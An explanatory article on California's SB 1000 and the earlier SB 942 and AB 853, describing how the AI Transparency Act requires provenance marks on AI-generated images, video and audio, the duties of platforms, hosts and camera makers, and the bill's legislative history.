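# California's SB 1000 and the rewritten AI Transparency Act

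## What the law covers and how AI-made media is marked

The California AI Transparency Act is a state law on pictures, video and sound produced by artificial intelligence. It requires makers of generative AI (AI that creates new images, recordings or text resembling the material it learned from) to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output and to give the public a free tool for reading those marks. Senate Bill 1000 (SB 1000) rewrote much of the Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and it took effect the same day, about eight weeks after the original version had come into force. The original version applied only to systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. According to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Act now applies to anyone who produces a generative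 AI system that is publicly accessible in California. The statute calls such a person a "covered provider" and the product a "GenAI system". SB 1000 also revised the rules for the free reading tool, set a new procedure for licensees who modify someone else's system, and ended the duty to offer users a visible or audible label.

The Act responds to people mistaking synthetic images, voices and video for real ones. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing in June, describes a fraud in Hong Kong that lost a multinational company $25.6 million. A likeness of the firm's chief financial officer ordered money transfers on a video call, and everyone on the call except the victim was a fake that the scammers had built from public footage. The analysis also cites Slovakia, where, days before the 2023 election, a recording spread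 in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of having rigged the vote. The committee's staff wrote that the recording influenced the election, but the news report they quote shows only that the candidate lost after it spread.

A mark would have helped in these cases only if the software that made the fakes had added one and somebody had checked for it. The Act addresses both conditions. Its central idea is provenance, meaning where a file came from and what has happened to it since.

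### Ways to mark one picture

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of a flooded subway station, downloads the result and posts it online, where it looks like any other news picture. The company behind the generator can mark the image in several ways, which differ considerably in what they establish and how they can be lost.

The oldest method is metadata, descriptive information stored in the same file as the picture. Cameras typically record their model, the time and sometimes the location this way, and an AI generator can write its name, version and the date into similar fields. This takes almost no effort, and ordinary software can read the result. But anyone with an editing program can delete or change the entry, so plain metadata proves only that somebody wrote it. A screenshot loses the metadata because it is a new file. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer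 Protection notes that metadata can also contain personal information, which is a concern once the public can read it.

A digital signature protects against forgery. The company's software computes a hash of the picture, a short number that changes if even one byte of the picture does. The company then signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the hash and use a matching public key to check the signature. If someone has repainted the water in the station, the new hash won't match the signed one. A certificate from an outside authority connects the key to the company's name. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a website is genuine (C2PA, 2025). A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact data. But someone can still delete the signature, which leaves an ordinary unsigned picture.

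C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a standards body under the Linux Foundation that has combined these two techniques. Its open standard defines a signed record, which it calls a Content Credential or manifest, with three parts:

- assertions, which are statements about the file;
- a claim, which connects those statements to the signer;
- the signature over the whole.

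Two assertions are required. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, ties the record to the file cryptographically, usually through a hash. For the subway picture, the generator would record that it had created a new image, add a statement that the image is AI-generated, log the tool and the time, then sign the record and embed it. The record can also include the prompt. If the user later retouches the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds an entry to the history.

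Checking the file can give three results, which C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains for non-specialists. "Valid" means the record is intact and nobody has tampered with it or the picture, but the signer may not be on C2PA's list of trusted signers. "Trusted" means the signer is on the list. "No Content Credentials found" means the file never had a record from a conforming tool or later lost it. C2PA states explicitly that its records carry no judgment about truth. A trusted record would show that a certain generator made the subway picture on a certain day, but not whether a real station flooded that morning.

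The record is also easy to lose. Taking a screenshot removes it, as does exporting the picture through a program that discards metadata. Social media sites routinely resize or recompress uploads, which changes the data even when the picture looks the same. Without a trusted timestamp, a record also becomes invalid when the signer's certificate expires. Many tools do not yet write or read records reliably. By mid-May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance program, although other products use the standard without having gone through it.

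To add an invisible watermark, the generator changes many pixels by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern that matching software can detect. The watermark can hold very little data, so it contains a short identifier and a pointer to where the full signed record is stored, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* explains. If a platform strips the embedded record from the subway picture, software can read the identifier from the pixels and fetch a copy of the full one.

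Sources disagree about how well watermarks last. C2PA says they are designed to survive screenshots and re-recording, but concedes that people can sometimes remove or fake them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the technology is in its infancy and that common screenshot tools, compression and image editors strip watermarks fairly easily. Part of the disagreement may arise because the committee uses "watermark" for visible logos as well as hidden signals. The rest depends on the watermarking technique, and only measurements of particular watermarks can settle it.

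The committee's other worry is harder to fix with engineering. A person can feed a genuine photograph into a generator and get it back unchanged except for the watermark. If the flooded station were real, someone could do this to discredit the picture. A watermark is therefore weaker evidence that a scene is invented than that the file passed through an AI system or that someone copied the signal.

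To fingerprint a picture, the company's software computes a number from the visible content and stores it in a log with the signed record, adding nothing to the picture itself. Unlike a hash, the fingerprint should change only slightly if the picture is cropped a little or converted to another format. When a copy of the subway picture turns up later with no record and no watermark, software can compute the copy's fingerprint and search the log for a close match. Nobody can strip the fingerprint out, because it isn't stored in the file. However, the method works only if the log survives and its owner allows searches. A close match is also only a probable one, so C2PA recommends that a person look at the result. It is doubtful that a log alone would comply with the Act, which requires a disclosure "in" the content.

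These methods partly make up for one another's weaknesses. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a technical report from Microsoft Research, examined signed records, watermarks and fingerprints together. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, the researchers modeled 60 combinations under realistic attacks, and only 20 reached what they call high-confidence authentication. This required either a valid C2PA record still in the file, with hashes that matched the content, or a watermark that led to such a record in outside storage. The researchers advised that public checking tools show only results of this quality and leave possible fingerprint matches to forensic specialists. This is a demanding standard for a law that now also applies to small developers.

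SB 1000 does not prescribe any of these techniques. In the final text, published by the news organization CalMatters (2026), the findings call for legislation to be "adaptive and technologically agnostic". The operative sections require marks that comply with, or work with, widely recognized industry standards. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, named C2PA's standard in its letter to the Legislature.

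### Hidden marks, visible labels and guesswork

Under the Act, a latent disclosure is a mark that software can read but people do not readily notice, such as metadata, a C2PA record or an invisible watermark. A manifest disclosure is a label that a person can easily see or hear, such as a caption reading "AI-generated" under the subway picture or a spoken notice at the start of a synthetic recording. The statute defined both words until September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) reproduces a version of the definitions in which manifest meant "easily perceived, understood, or recognized by a natural person" and latent meant present but not manifest. SB 1000 deleted both definitions but still uses "latent disclosure" for the central duty, so the old meaning remains the natural one.

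The provider must, as far as is technically feasible, include a latent disclosure in content that its system creates or alters, apart from listed small edits such as cropping. The disclosure has to give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It can give this information directly or through a link to a permanent web page, so a provider could use a watermark with a short identifier and keep a fuller record elsewhere.

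A statistical detector estimates whether media is AI-made instead of reading a mark. It is a program trained on large collections of real and generated examples to recognize the fine patterns that tend to occur in each. Given the subway picture, it might return a score of 85 percent likely to be AI-made. It needs no mark and no help from the company that built the generator, which is useful when the maker of a fake has reason to hide its origin. But it may flag a genuine photograph with odd lighting, or miss the output of a generator that came out after its training. C2PA treats deepfake detection as a separate forensic method that can work alongside its records.

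If a provider's verification tool finds an intact mark, it shows the provider, the system and the date recorded there. If it finds none, the checker learns very little. The picture may be a real photograph, or it may have lost its mark in a screenshot. It may also come from another company's generator, which the tool might not detect because the Act requires it to cover only its own provider's system.

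The original 2024 law called this free service an "AI detection tool", which could suggest that it guesses whether media was made by AI. SB 1000 renamed it a "disclosure verification tool". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported the bill, described the change as a move from passive detection to embedded disclosure.

The Act's marking and verification duties apply only to image, video and audio content, or combinations of them, and not to text. The definition of a GenAI system includes systems that generate text, so the developer of a chatbot can be a covered provider. But if a chatbot both writes essays and draws pictures, only the pictures need marks. C2PA's standard supports PDF and office documents, but the Act does not require anyone to use it for them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives a technical reason for caution, which is that standards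 for watermarking images and video have made progress, while it is "far less clear" how to watermark text.

### Who has duties

The committee's analysis describes California's plan in three steps: label AI content "fake", label a significant portion of real content "real", and display the labels prominently online. Those two words oversimplify, since an AI-made illustration need not deceive anybody and a genuine photograph can mislead. Senator Josh Becker, the bill's author, said more modestly in his office's August release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), that the aim is to give people better information and let them decide what to trust.

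The three steps explain why the Act reaches well beyond AI developers. Someone has to mark real recordings as they are made, and someone has to keep the marks intact and show them to the public. AB 853, a 2025 law, created the duties of hosting platforms and camera makers. It also created those of large online platforms, but AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026) rewrote them on the same day that SB 1000 became law.

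| Who | Whom the term covers | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered provider | Anyone who creates, codes or otherwise produces a GenAI system publicly accessible in California | Put latent disclosures in images, video and audio; make a free verification tool available | September 30, 2026, in the present form |
| Third-party licensee | Someone who uses or adapts a GenAI system under a license from its covered provider | After a notice of noncompliance, fix the system or stop using it and making it available, and report which | September 30, 2026, in the present form |
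| Large online platform | A social media, file-sharing or mass messaging platform, or a search engine, with more than 2 million unique monthly users | Detect provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it | January 1, 2027 |
| GenAI hosting platform | A website or app that offers a GenAI system's source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for download | Not knowingly offer systems that fail to place the required disclosures | January 1, 2027 |
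| Capture device manufacturer | A producer of cameras, phones or voice recorders for sale in California, but not a mere assembler | Offer latent disclosures in recordings and embed them by default | January 1, 2028, for devices first produced for sale from that date |

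## The first two versions: SB 942 in 2024 and AB 853 in 2025

California's three-step plan to label synthetic content, label real content and display the labels dates to at least the first half of 2024. *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that June, traces the plan to the committee's earlier work on AB 3211, a bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. The staff wrote that the plan, which then covered everything that cameras and recorders produce, could "theoretically" solve the problem of telling real media from synthetic. By 2026 the committee spoke only of labeling a significant portion of real content, which is closer to what California has enacted.

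AB 3211 covered all three steps at once. According to legislative analyses that CalMatters reproduces, it would have required AI developers to embed provenance data and test how easily someone could fake it. Platforms with at least two million monthly users in California would have had to label synthetic content visibly, even if its provenance data was missing or unreadable. Makers of recording devices would have had to offer their own marks, and penalties could have reached $100,000 for an intentional violation. The bill died on the Senate floor. Senator Becker's SB 942, which covered only the first step, became law.

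### How SB 942 shrank

Becker introduced SB 942 on January 17, 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, describes a bill that required both visible and imperceptible marks on AI-generated content and required providers to register with the state's Department of Technology. The department would have run a public registry with links to every provider's detection tool and could have charged a registration fee.

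TechNet, a technology industry association, objected in April in a letter sent on behalf of a coalition, *SB 942 (Wicks)* (2024). The letter supported the aim of building trust in online content but opposed the detection tool, the two kinds of watermark and the registry. Becker dropped the registry in May. The May draft, preserved as the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), still covered text. It required providers to offer a tool that let people ask to what extent the provider's system had produced a given piece of writing. AI-written text also had to include a visible notice that was, where technically feasible, permanent or difficult to remove. This probably wouldn't work for an essay, since anyone can copy the paragraphs without the notice.

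The Senate passed this version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then rewrote most of it. The committee's draft made the visible label an option that providers had to offer users. It also removed text from the list of content to be marked, but still contained the vague phrase "other digital content". The committee's staff explained that embedding disclosures in text was not yet feasible at scale, and suggested that Becker make the exclusion of text explicit. The final law did so by naming only images, video, audio and combinations of them.

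Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, raised a more basic doubt about the detection tool, pointing out that one of the largest AI detectors had rated parts of the United States Constitution as very likely to be AI-generated. The committee's staff replied that SB 942 required something easier, because a provider had to recognize only its own system's output and would know exactly which marks to look for. A company running its generator online could also log its files' hashes and compare an uploaded file against them. This answer is good for an unchanged file but weaker for a screenshot, which would have a different hash.

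In June the bill's supporters were PERK Advocacy, a children's educational rights group, and Transparency Coalition.ai. Its opponents included TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce. On August 24, TechNet's letter *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024) changed the coalition's position to neutral. TechNet still expected the bill to require significant investment and some innovation, but said that the amendments and the later start date had eased its concerns about feasibility. The final version no longer required each hidden mark to identify which parts of the content AI had made or changed.

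The Senate gave the bill final approval on August 29 with two votes against, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024), and Governor Newsom signed it on September 19. The new chapter entered the code on January 1, 2025, which is the start date given in Becker's announcement, the California State Senate's *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*. Its duties, however, were to apply from January 1, 2026, according to the California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024).

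SB 942 gave four duties to providers above its threshold of one million monthly visitors or users:

- make a free AI detection tool available to the public;
- offer users the option of a manifest disclosure;
- put a latent disclosure in image, video and audio output;
- require licensees by contract to preserve the system's ability to add that hidden mark, and revoke the license of anyone known to have removed it.

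### The gaps that AB 853 was meant to fill

SB 942 left most of the work of checking a picture to the viewer. Someone who doubted a picture on social media had to guess which company's generator might have made it, find that company's detection tool and upload the file. The platform might already have removed the mark when the picture was posted. Genuine photographs had no marks either, so viewers could infer little from a missing one.

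Wicks returned to these problems in 2025 with AB 853. The bill began in February as a placeholder that made a trivial change to the Act, and its real contents were added on March 28. Its sponsor was the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group whose concerns include AI and elections. SB 942 had supplied the first step of the three-step plan, labels on synthetic content. AB 853 added the other two, labels on real recordings and the display of labels, by placing duties on camera makers and platforms respectively. It also supported the first step by restricting websites that distribute generators without working marks.

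AB 853 delayed the whole Act from January 1 to August 2, 2026. The Assembly's floor analysis says the delay was meant to align California with the European Union's AI Act. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the delay did not change the main burdens on AI developers. The new duties were to start in 2027 and 2028.

### What a platform must detect, show and preserve

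AB 853 defines a large online platform as a public social media, file-sharing, mass messaging or stand-alone search service that meets two conditions. The service must distribute content to people who did not help create it, and it must have exceeded 2,000,000 unique monthly users in the previous 12 months. A direct messaging service qualifies only if it lets someone send content to more than 100 people at once. The definition excludes broadband and telecommunications services. It does not specify that the two million users must be in California.

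Suppose that in 2027 someone posts the AI-generated picture of the flooded subway station on such a platform, with its C2PA record still attached. Under AB 853, the platform has to detect the record, because the duty covers provenance data that is embedded in or attached to content and that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. The platform's interface then has to tell users clearly:

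- whether provenance data is available;
- which GenAI system created or substantially altered the picture, or which camera took it;
- whether any digital signatures are available.

The platform must also let users inspect all available system provenance data that follows such specifications. System provenance data excludes anything that could reasonably be associated with a particular user. The platform may display the data in its own interface, let users download a copy of the picture with the data attached, or link to another website or app that shows it.

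If the picture arrives without a record, the platform has nothing to detect. AB 853 does not require it to run a statistical detector or to warn users that the picture's origin is unknown. AB 3211 would have required more, which matters because a deceptive user can avoid carrying over the record by posting a screenshot. Platforms may also be unable to read every mark that the Act accepts from AI providers.

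AB 853 also forbids a platform to "knowingly strip" standard-compliant system provenance data or digital signatures from content that people upload or that it distributes, to the extent technically feasible. Many disputes could depend on what the platform knew and what was feasible. Engineers at a platform that recompresses uploads usually know how this affects metadata, so the company could hardly claim ignorance and would have to argue that preserving the data or signatures was not feasible.

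These platform duties never applied in their original form because AB 2713, a 2026 law also from Wicks, rewrote them. According to a summary on CalMatters, the bill requires platforms to detect system provenance data "embedded into, attached to, or associated with" content. "Associated with" appears to include a record stored elsewhere, which a platform might find through a watermark. An April version, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026), would have barred platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from content that users download. It would also have let platforms offer the data as a separate file, provided that people could not easily integrate it into unrelated content. In August, Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) still described preserving the data in downloads as part of the bill.

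### What a host may not offer

Many generators are available as model weights that anyone can download and run on their own computer. AB 853 defines a GenAI hosting platform as a website or app that offers such weights or a system's source code, whether or not it charges. From January 1, 2027, a hosting platform may not knowingly make available a GenAI system that does not make the disclosures described in Section 22757.3, the section on marks.

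An earlier draft had no knowledge requirement and covered any website that made a GenAI system available for use. The final definition leaves out a company that only lets visitors run a generator on its servers, though such a company may well be a covered provider. AB 853 does not require hosts to test the models that people upload, and it does not define what counts as knowing. A host would presumably be treated as knowing if a model's page advertised output without watermarks, but probably not if the model was obscure and its page didn't mention watermarks, at least until somebody complained.

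The drafting is careless. The definition refers to weights available for download, followed by "by a resident of the state", a phrase left over from the earlier draft, which covered systems "available for use by a resident". The defined term is "GenAI hosting platform", but the prohibition applies to a "GenAI system hosting platform". A court would probably overlook both errors, but SB 1000 reprinted the definition a year later without correcting it.

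### What a camera must be able to record

The duty on capture device manufacturers starts on January 1, 2028, and applies to devices first produced for sale in California on or after that date. A capture device is anything that can record photographs, audio or video. The statute's examples are still and video cameras, voice recorders, and phones with built-in cameras or microphones, but the list is not exhaustive. Laptops, doorbell cameras and dashboard cameras seem to fit as well.

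The manufacturer has to give users the option of including a latent disclosure in what they record. The disclosure must contain the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date on which the content was created or altered. The device must also embed these disclosures by default, so a new phone would mark its photographs unless its owner turned the marks off. The manufacturer has to comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards.

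Nothing in this list identifies the photographer or the location. The mark also doesn't prove that a scene is real. If someone photographs a screen showing the fake subway picture, the phone can accurately record its own name and the time, and the new photo will have a camera's mark. The second step of the committee's plan will take years to have much effect, because devices made before 2028 can go on producing unmarked recordings.

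### The arguments over AB 853

CITED argued that the two new duties would be more useful together than separately, because marks from cameras would let the public tell human recordings from synthetic ones, and platforms would show those marks where people see the content. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit consumer group, expected the bill to speed up adoption of voluntary standards such as C2PA's. In *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law*, the group's policy analyst Grace Gedye also presented the law as protection against scammers who use deepfakes. Truepic, which sells authentication technology, supported the bill too.

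The Assembly committee's staff argued for regulating cameras on the practical ground that the state could more easily enforce a duty on their manufacturers. Only a limited number of companies make capture devices, whereas AI generators are numerous and open-source code makes them even easier to obtain. The staff also said that people record far less content than AI systems generate, but they gave no figures, and this is not obviously true given how many people have phones. The argument about the number of companies is stronger and does not depend on this claim.

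TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association replied that the technology was not ready. They wrote that only a handful of devices could include provenance data by default in spring 2025, and they were not sure that any video camera could. The committee's staff largely agreed. They found Nikon and Leica cameras that could embed the data, but no video camera or smartphone on the market that could. But they argued that working cameras proved the hardware was possible, that free code already existed for images, video and audio, and that a legal duty would give manufacturers a reason to use it. For platforms, the staff pointed to Meta, which already read C2PA data to label AI content but did not let users see the data itself.

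The industry groups proposed requiring each manufacturer to offer at least one product with provenance features and exempting equipment sold to businesses. Customers who did not want the features could then avoid paying for them. The Legislature accepted neither suggestion, but it gave manufacturers until 2028 to comply and limited the duty based on feasibility and existing standards. It also removed several provisions from earlier drafts, including a notice on first use, an indicator showing when the device was adding provenance data, and access to the secure hardware for other companies' apps.

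Platforms won more concessions. The March draft required them to retain any available provenance data. Opponents objected that data can disappear for harmless technical reasons, such as compression, and asked for a ban on intentional removal instead. The final wording is close to that request, since it includes the word "knowingly" and is limited to what is technically feasible. The committee's staff had also warned that a duty to retain all provenance data could expose personal information, and the final text protects only system provenance data. Amendments of September 5 removed advertising networks and web browsers from the definition of a large online platform. They also deleted a ban on software designed mainly to remove latent disclosures, so AB 853 does not prohibit developers from offering such software.

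None of this satisfied the bill's opponents. TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association said the September amendments had created new compliance burdens and the bill still did not settle who was responsible for embedded content hosted on another site. They also thought it premature to extend an Act that had not yet started. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics companies, accused the Legislature of regulating before the tools for compliance were "widely available, widely adopted, or even fully developed". The industry also objected that duties on large platforms do nothing about fringe sites that ignore provenance standards, where people who want to deceive can post first. This objection is harder to answer with amendments than the others.

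The Senate passed the bill by 30 votes to 6 on September 11, and the Assembly agreed to the Senate's changes the next day by 60 to 4. Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, as Chapter 674 of that year's statutes. In his signing message, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), he called the bill a "critical step" but wrote that some stakeholders feared unintended consequences, "including impairment of user privacy". He encouraged the Legislature to address technical feasibility problems in 2026, before the law took effect, without jeopardizing its purpose. He did not specify which provisions needed changing. The Legislature responded with SB 1000, mainly for AI providers, and AB 2713 for platforms.

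### How the AB 853 sections fit the rewritten Act

AB 853 put its new duties in three sections of the code: 22757.3.1 for platforms, 22757.3.2 for hosts and 22757.3.3 for camera makers. SB 1000 did not amend them. The text on CalMatters (2026) amends the definitions and the sections on the verification tool and marks, then skips to penalties. But all three sections depend on terms or rules that SB 1000 changed.

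SB 1000's changes to the definitions caused few problems for the platform section, even before AB 2713 rewrote it. SB 1000 narrowed "provenance data" to information in a format that complies with, or works with, a standards body's specifications. AB 853 had already limited the platforms' duty to standard-compliant data, so the new definition mostly repeats that limit. SB 1000 also deleted the definition of "personal provenance data", a term that AB 853's final platform section does not use. The camera section still requires a "latent disclosure" although the Act no longer defines "latent", but the section's list of required information makes the meaning reasonably clear.

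The host section's cross-reference to Section 22757.3 still points to the marking duty. When AB 853 passed, Section 22757.3 required marks only from providers above the million-user threshold, so a host could offer a hobbyist's image model without them. SB 1000 removed the threshold, and on the most natural reading the hobbyist's model now needs marks before a host can knowingly offer it in 2027. The Legislature left the wording of the host section unchanged but extended its reach from the most popular systems to nearly every downloadable generator of images, video or sound.

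The prohibition is best read as letting hosts continue to offer models that only write text. Read literally, it covers any GenAI system that does not place disclosures, including these models, but Section 22757.3 does not require disclosures in text. SB 1000 moved the license terms from subdivision (c) of Section 22757.3 to subdivision (b). This made the reference to subdivision (c) in AB 853's version of the penalty section outdated, and SB 1000 amends the penalty section as well.

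## How SB 1000 was written and passed, February to September 2026

Senator Becker introduced SB 1000 on February 9, 2026, less than four months after Governor Newsom's signing message had encouraged the Legislature to revisit the Act. Unlike AB 853, which CITED had proposed and lobbied for as its sponsor, SB 1000 had no outside sponsor. Even the first draft changed the Act substantially by removing the user threshold, ending the duty to offer a manifest disclosure and redefining provenance data. Senate staff nevertheless described the bill as a clean-up that had come out of many conversations with interested groups.

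### Becker's reasons

In a written statement, which CalMatters reproduces with the legislative analyses, Becker gave two main reasons for amending a law that had not yet taken effect. The first was that the 2024 wording no longer fit the technology. He wrote that the leading ways of embedding provenance "are not accurately described by the law", and that some marks could not yet withstand file compression, added noise or deliberate forgery. He did not specify which words were out of date, but a likely candidate is the old definition of provenance data, which covered only data embedded in a file or included in its metadata. If a watermark in the flooded subway picture led to a signed record in outside storage, the old definition would not cover that record. SB 1000 defines provenance data by its format, not by where it is stored.

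The second reason is that AB 853 required platforms to look only for data that complied with a standard, but according to Becker, SB 942 did not require AI developers to follow one. Suppose the company behind the subway picture had invented its own kind of mark. Its detection tool could read the mark, but a social media site would have no duty to look for it, and the site's users would never see the information.

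This gap was real, but Becker overstated it. SB 942 did require latent disclosures to follow "widely accepted industry standards", as the trade publication TechInformed noted in August. But the two laws used different tests, since companies can widely accept a standard that no standards body has adopted. The February draft of SB 1000 would have made the gap worse by deleting SB 942's requirement and letting a provider use a nonstandard mark if its own tool could detect it. The March version reversed this and required every latent disclosure to comply with, or work with, widely accepted industry standards. The final text changes "widely accepted" to "widely recognized" and still does not mention a standards body in the marking duty. The two tests therefore still differ on paper, although a C2PA record should pass both.

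Becker also argued for removing the user threshold because marking content costs little compared with developing a model. He argued that visible labels make unlabeled content look authentic.

### Four texts in seven months

CalMatters reproduces six versions of the bill, but the last three have the same wording. Becker amended the first on March 26, before any hearing. The Senate's privacy committee approved the new version by 8 votes to 1 on April 13, with Senator Jones against. Two weeks later the Senate Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its suspense file, where it holds bills with possible costs to the state for a later decision. The committee's staff wrote in an analysis for that hearing that a wider definition of covered provider might lead to more court cases, at an unknown cost. The committee released the bill on May 14 by 5 votes to 0. The full Senate passed it on May 19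 by 33 to 1, with Senator Choi against.

Much of the final law was added after the Senate approved the bill in May. Becker revised the definitions, privacy rules and license terms on June 9. The Assembly's privacy committee passed the bill 15 to 0 on June 16, and its Appropriations Committee passed it 10 to 0 on July 1. The last amendments came on August 21, the final day for members to amend bills on the floor, according to the California State Assembly's *2026 Legislative Calendar* (2026). That day, the Assembly voted 55 to 17 to suspend one of its procedural rules for the bill, the only vote in the bill's history that drew significant opposition.

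Four days later the Assembly passed SB 1000 by 72 to 0. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the bill returned to the Senate for a vote on the changes, known as concurrence. All 40 senators, including Jones and Choi, voted for the final version on August 27. The Legislature sent it to Newsom on September 2. He signed it on September 30, and the Secretary of State numbered it Chapter 861 of the year's statutes the same day.

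| Subject | February 9 | March 26 | June 9 | August 21 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered providers | User threshold removed | No change | No change | No change |
| Verification tool | New name; new rules on personal information | Limits on demanding personal information for access | Third-party tools allowed; stricter privacy rules | No change |
| Latent disclosure | Must show AI involvement; link to industry standards dropped | Link to industry standards restored | Whole duty limited to what is technically feasible | No change, apart from assistive technology |
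| Manifest disclosure | Duty to offer it removed | No change | Definition removed | No change |
| Third-party licensees | Provider must revoke the license within 48 hours, not 96 | No change | 72 hours; no duty to monitor licensees | Choice between termination and a notice; reports to the Attorney General |
| Assistive technology | Exemption for some accessibility products | Exemption removed | Latent disclosure must identify such systems | Exemption until 2029; ban on false claims |
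| Entertainment exemption | Only video games without highly realistic output | Wording clarified | Broad exemption of 2024 restored | Only video games |
| Penalties | No change | No change | No change | New penalty for false claims; limit on earlier lawsuits |

The bill's provisions on accessibility and entertainment changed repeatedly. Becker first proposed an exemption for accessibility products, then withdrew it, then required a special statement in the latent disclosure, and finally gave assistive technology a temporary exemption. In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that, after negotiations with industry, the bill no longer changed the scope of the entertainment exemption. Nine weeks later, the final amendments removed television, streaming, movies and "interactive experiences" from the exemption, so the June analysis is out of date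 on this point.

### The findings and the urgency clause

SB 1000 opens with four findings, which did not change between February and September. The Legislature declares that:

- people need to be able to check where online content came from, in order to combat misinformation, fraud and extortion;
- conflicting manifest and latent information about a file damages trust;
- provenance technology is still developing, so legislation has to be adaptable and should not favor one technique;
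- the state should therefore encourage widely accepted technical standards and their further development.

Findings create no duties, but a court can use them to interpret an unclear provision. The third and fourth findings would help a provider whose new kind of watermark works with existing standards. The second only partly justifies ending the duty to offer manifest disclosures, because its reasoning applies to visible labels that contradict the hidden data, not to those that agree with it.

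The bill contains an urgency clause, so it took effect as soon as Newsom signed it. According to the California State Assembly's calendar, bills enacted by October 2 ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2027, so the clause brought the new rules forward by three months. The clause also meant that the bill needed a two-thirds vote in each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, which it won easily.

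An urgency bill also has to state the facts that make immediate effect necessary. For this, SB 1000 repeats its first finding, a general concern about misinformation, almost word for word. That concern explains why provenance matters, but not why the rewrite could not wait until January. The clause does not mention the practical reason, which was that the old rules were due to take effect on August 2.

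### Who took a position

Organizations state their positions on bills in letters to legislative committees, whose staff record them. "Support if amended" means that an organization would support a bill if its author made certain changes. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported three such positions, including one from Disability Rights California, an advocacy organization for people with disabilities, but it left these groups off its list of registered supporters. Each date below is the date of the letter or, if that is unknown, of the first committee analysis that records the position.

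| Organization | Position | Date | Text addressed | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForensicVB | Support | April 13 | February or March | Visible labels can misdirect criminal investigations |
| Transparency Coalition.ai | Support | April 13 | February or March | Users need clear information about origin |
| CITED | Support if amended | April 13 | February or March | Keep the option of a visible label |
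| Disability Rights California | Support if amended | June 9 | Probably March | Exempt voice tools for disabled speakers |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | Support | June 16 | February or March | Wider coverage protects consumers |
| TechNet | Support if amended | June 16 | June | Exempt business uses and make licensees directly responsible |

Some of the letters were soon out of date because the bill's wording kept changing. CITED praised the bill for removing the vague phrase "interactive experiences" from the entertainment exemption. Becker had put the phrase back by the time the Assembly committee quoted this praise in June, and he did not remove it again until August. The Center for AI and Digital Policy welcomed wording about AI-generated content that the June amendments had already replaced.

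TechNet opposed SB 942 for much of 2024 before becoming neutral, but by 2026 it wanted the Legislature to correct the law before August. It was pleased that SB 1000 dropped visible labels, which it called unfeasible. CITED objected to that change, but no version of the bill included visible labels.

The later amendments gave each of the three conditional supporters something. In June Becker made the list of minor modifications more precise, as CITED had requested, by changing "resizing" to "file resizing" and deleting "resampling". In August he gave licensees duties of their own, which TechNet had wanted, and temporarily exempted assistive technology. But the final text has no general exemption for business uses and does not restore the manifest disclosure.

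It is unclear whether these concessions won the groups' full support. CalMatters lists TechNet and CITED as supporters but gives no date. The Senate's floor analysis lists only ForensicVB, Transparency Coalition.ai and the Center for AI and Digital Policy as supporters as of August 25.

No organization registered opposition at any stage. This shows that the organized groups following the bill preferred it to the old law, even where they disliked parts of it. It is much weaker evidence that the new duties are easy to meet, because removing the user threshold mainly affects small companies and individual developers, and the lists of positions include no group speaking specifically for them.

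### Eight weeks under the old rules

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 1000 as a set of adjustments to be made before the Act started on August 2. If the bill had passed by then, providers could have gone straight to the new rules. Instead, the 2024 rules, whose start AB 853 had delayed, applied for 59 days.

The legislative calendar made the target hard to meet. SB 1000 became ready for its final Assembly debate on July 2, the day the summer recess was due to begin, and the Legislature returned on August 3, the day after the target date. Unfinished negotiations probably also contributed, since the August amendments dealt with licensees and assistive technology, both of which had drawn objections in June. On August 10, TechInformed found the bill 61st on the Assembly's list of measures awaiting a final vote. The Assembly's floor analysis of the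 August 21 text still described the bill as an update to be made before August 2.

The Legislature and Newsom both contributed to the delay. The Senate's final vote came 25 days after the old rules started, and the bill took another 6 days to reach Newsom. He signed it 28 days later, on the last day allowed. If he had signed it the day it arrived, the old rules would have applied for about a month.

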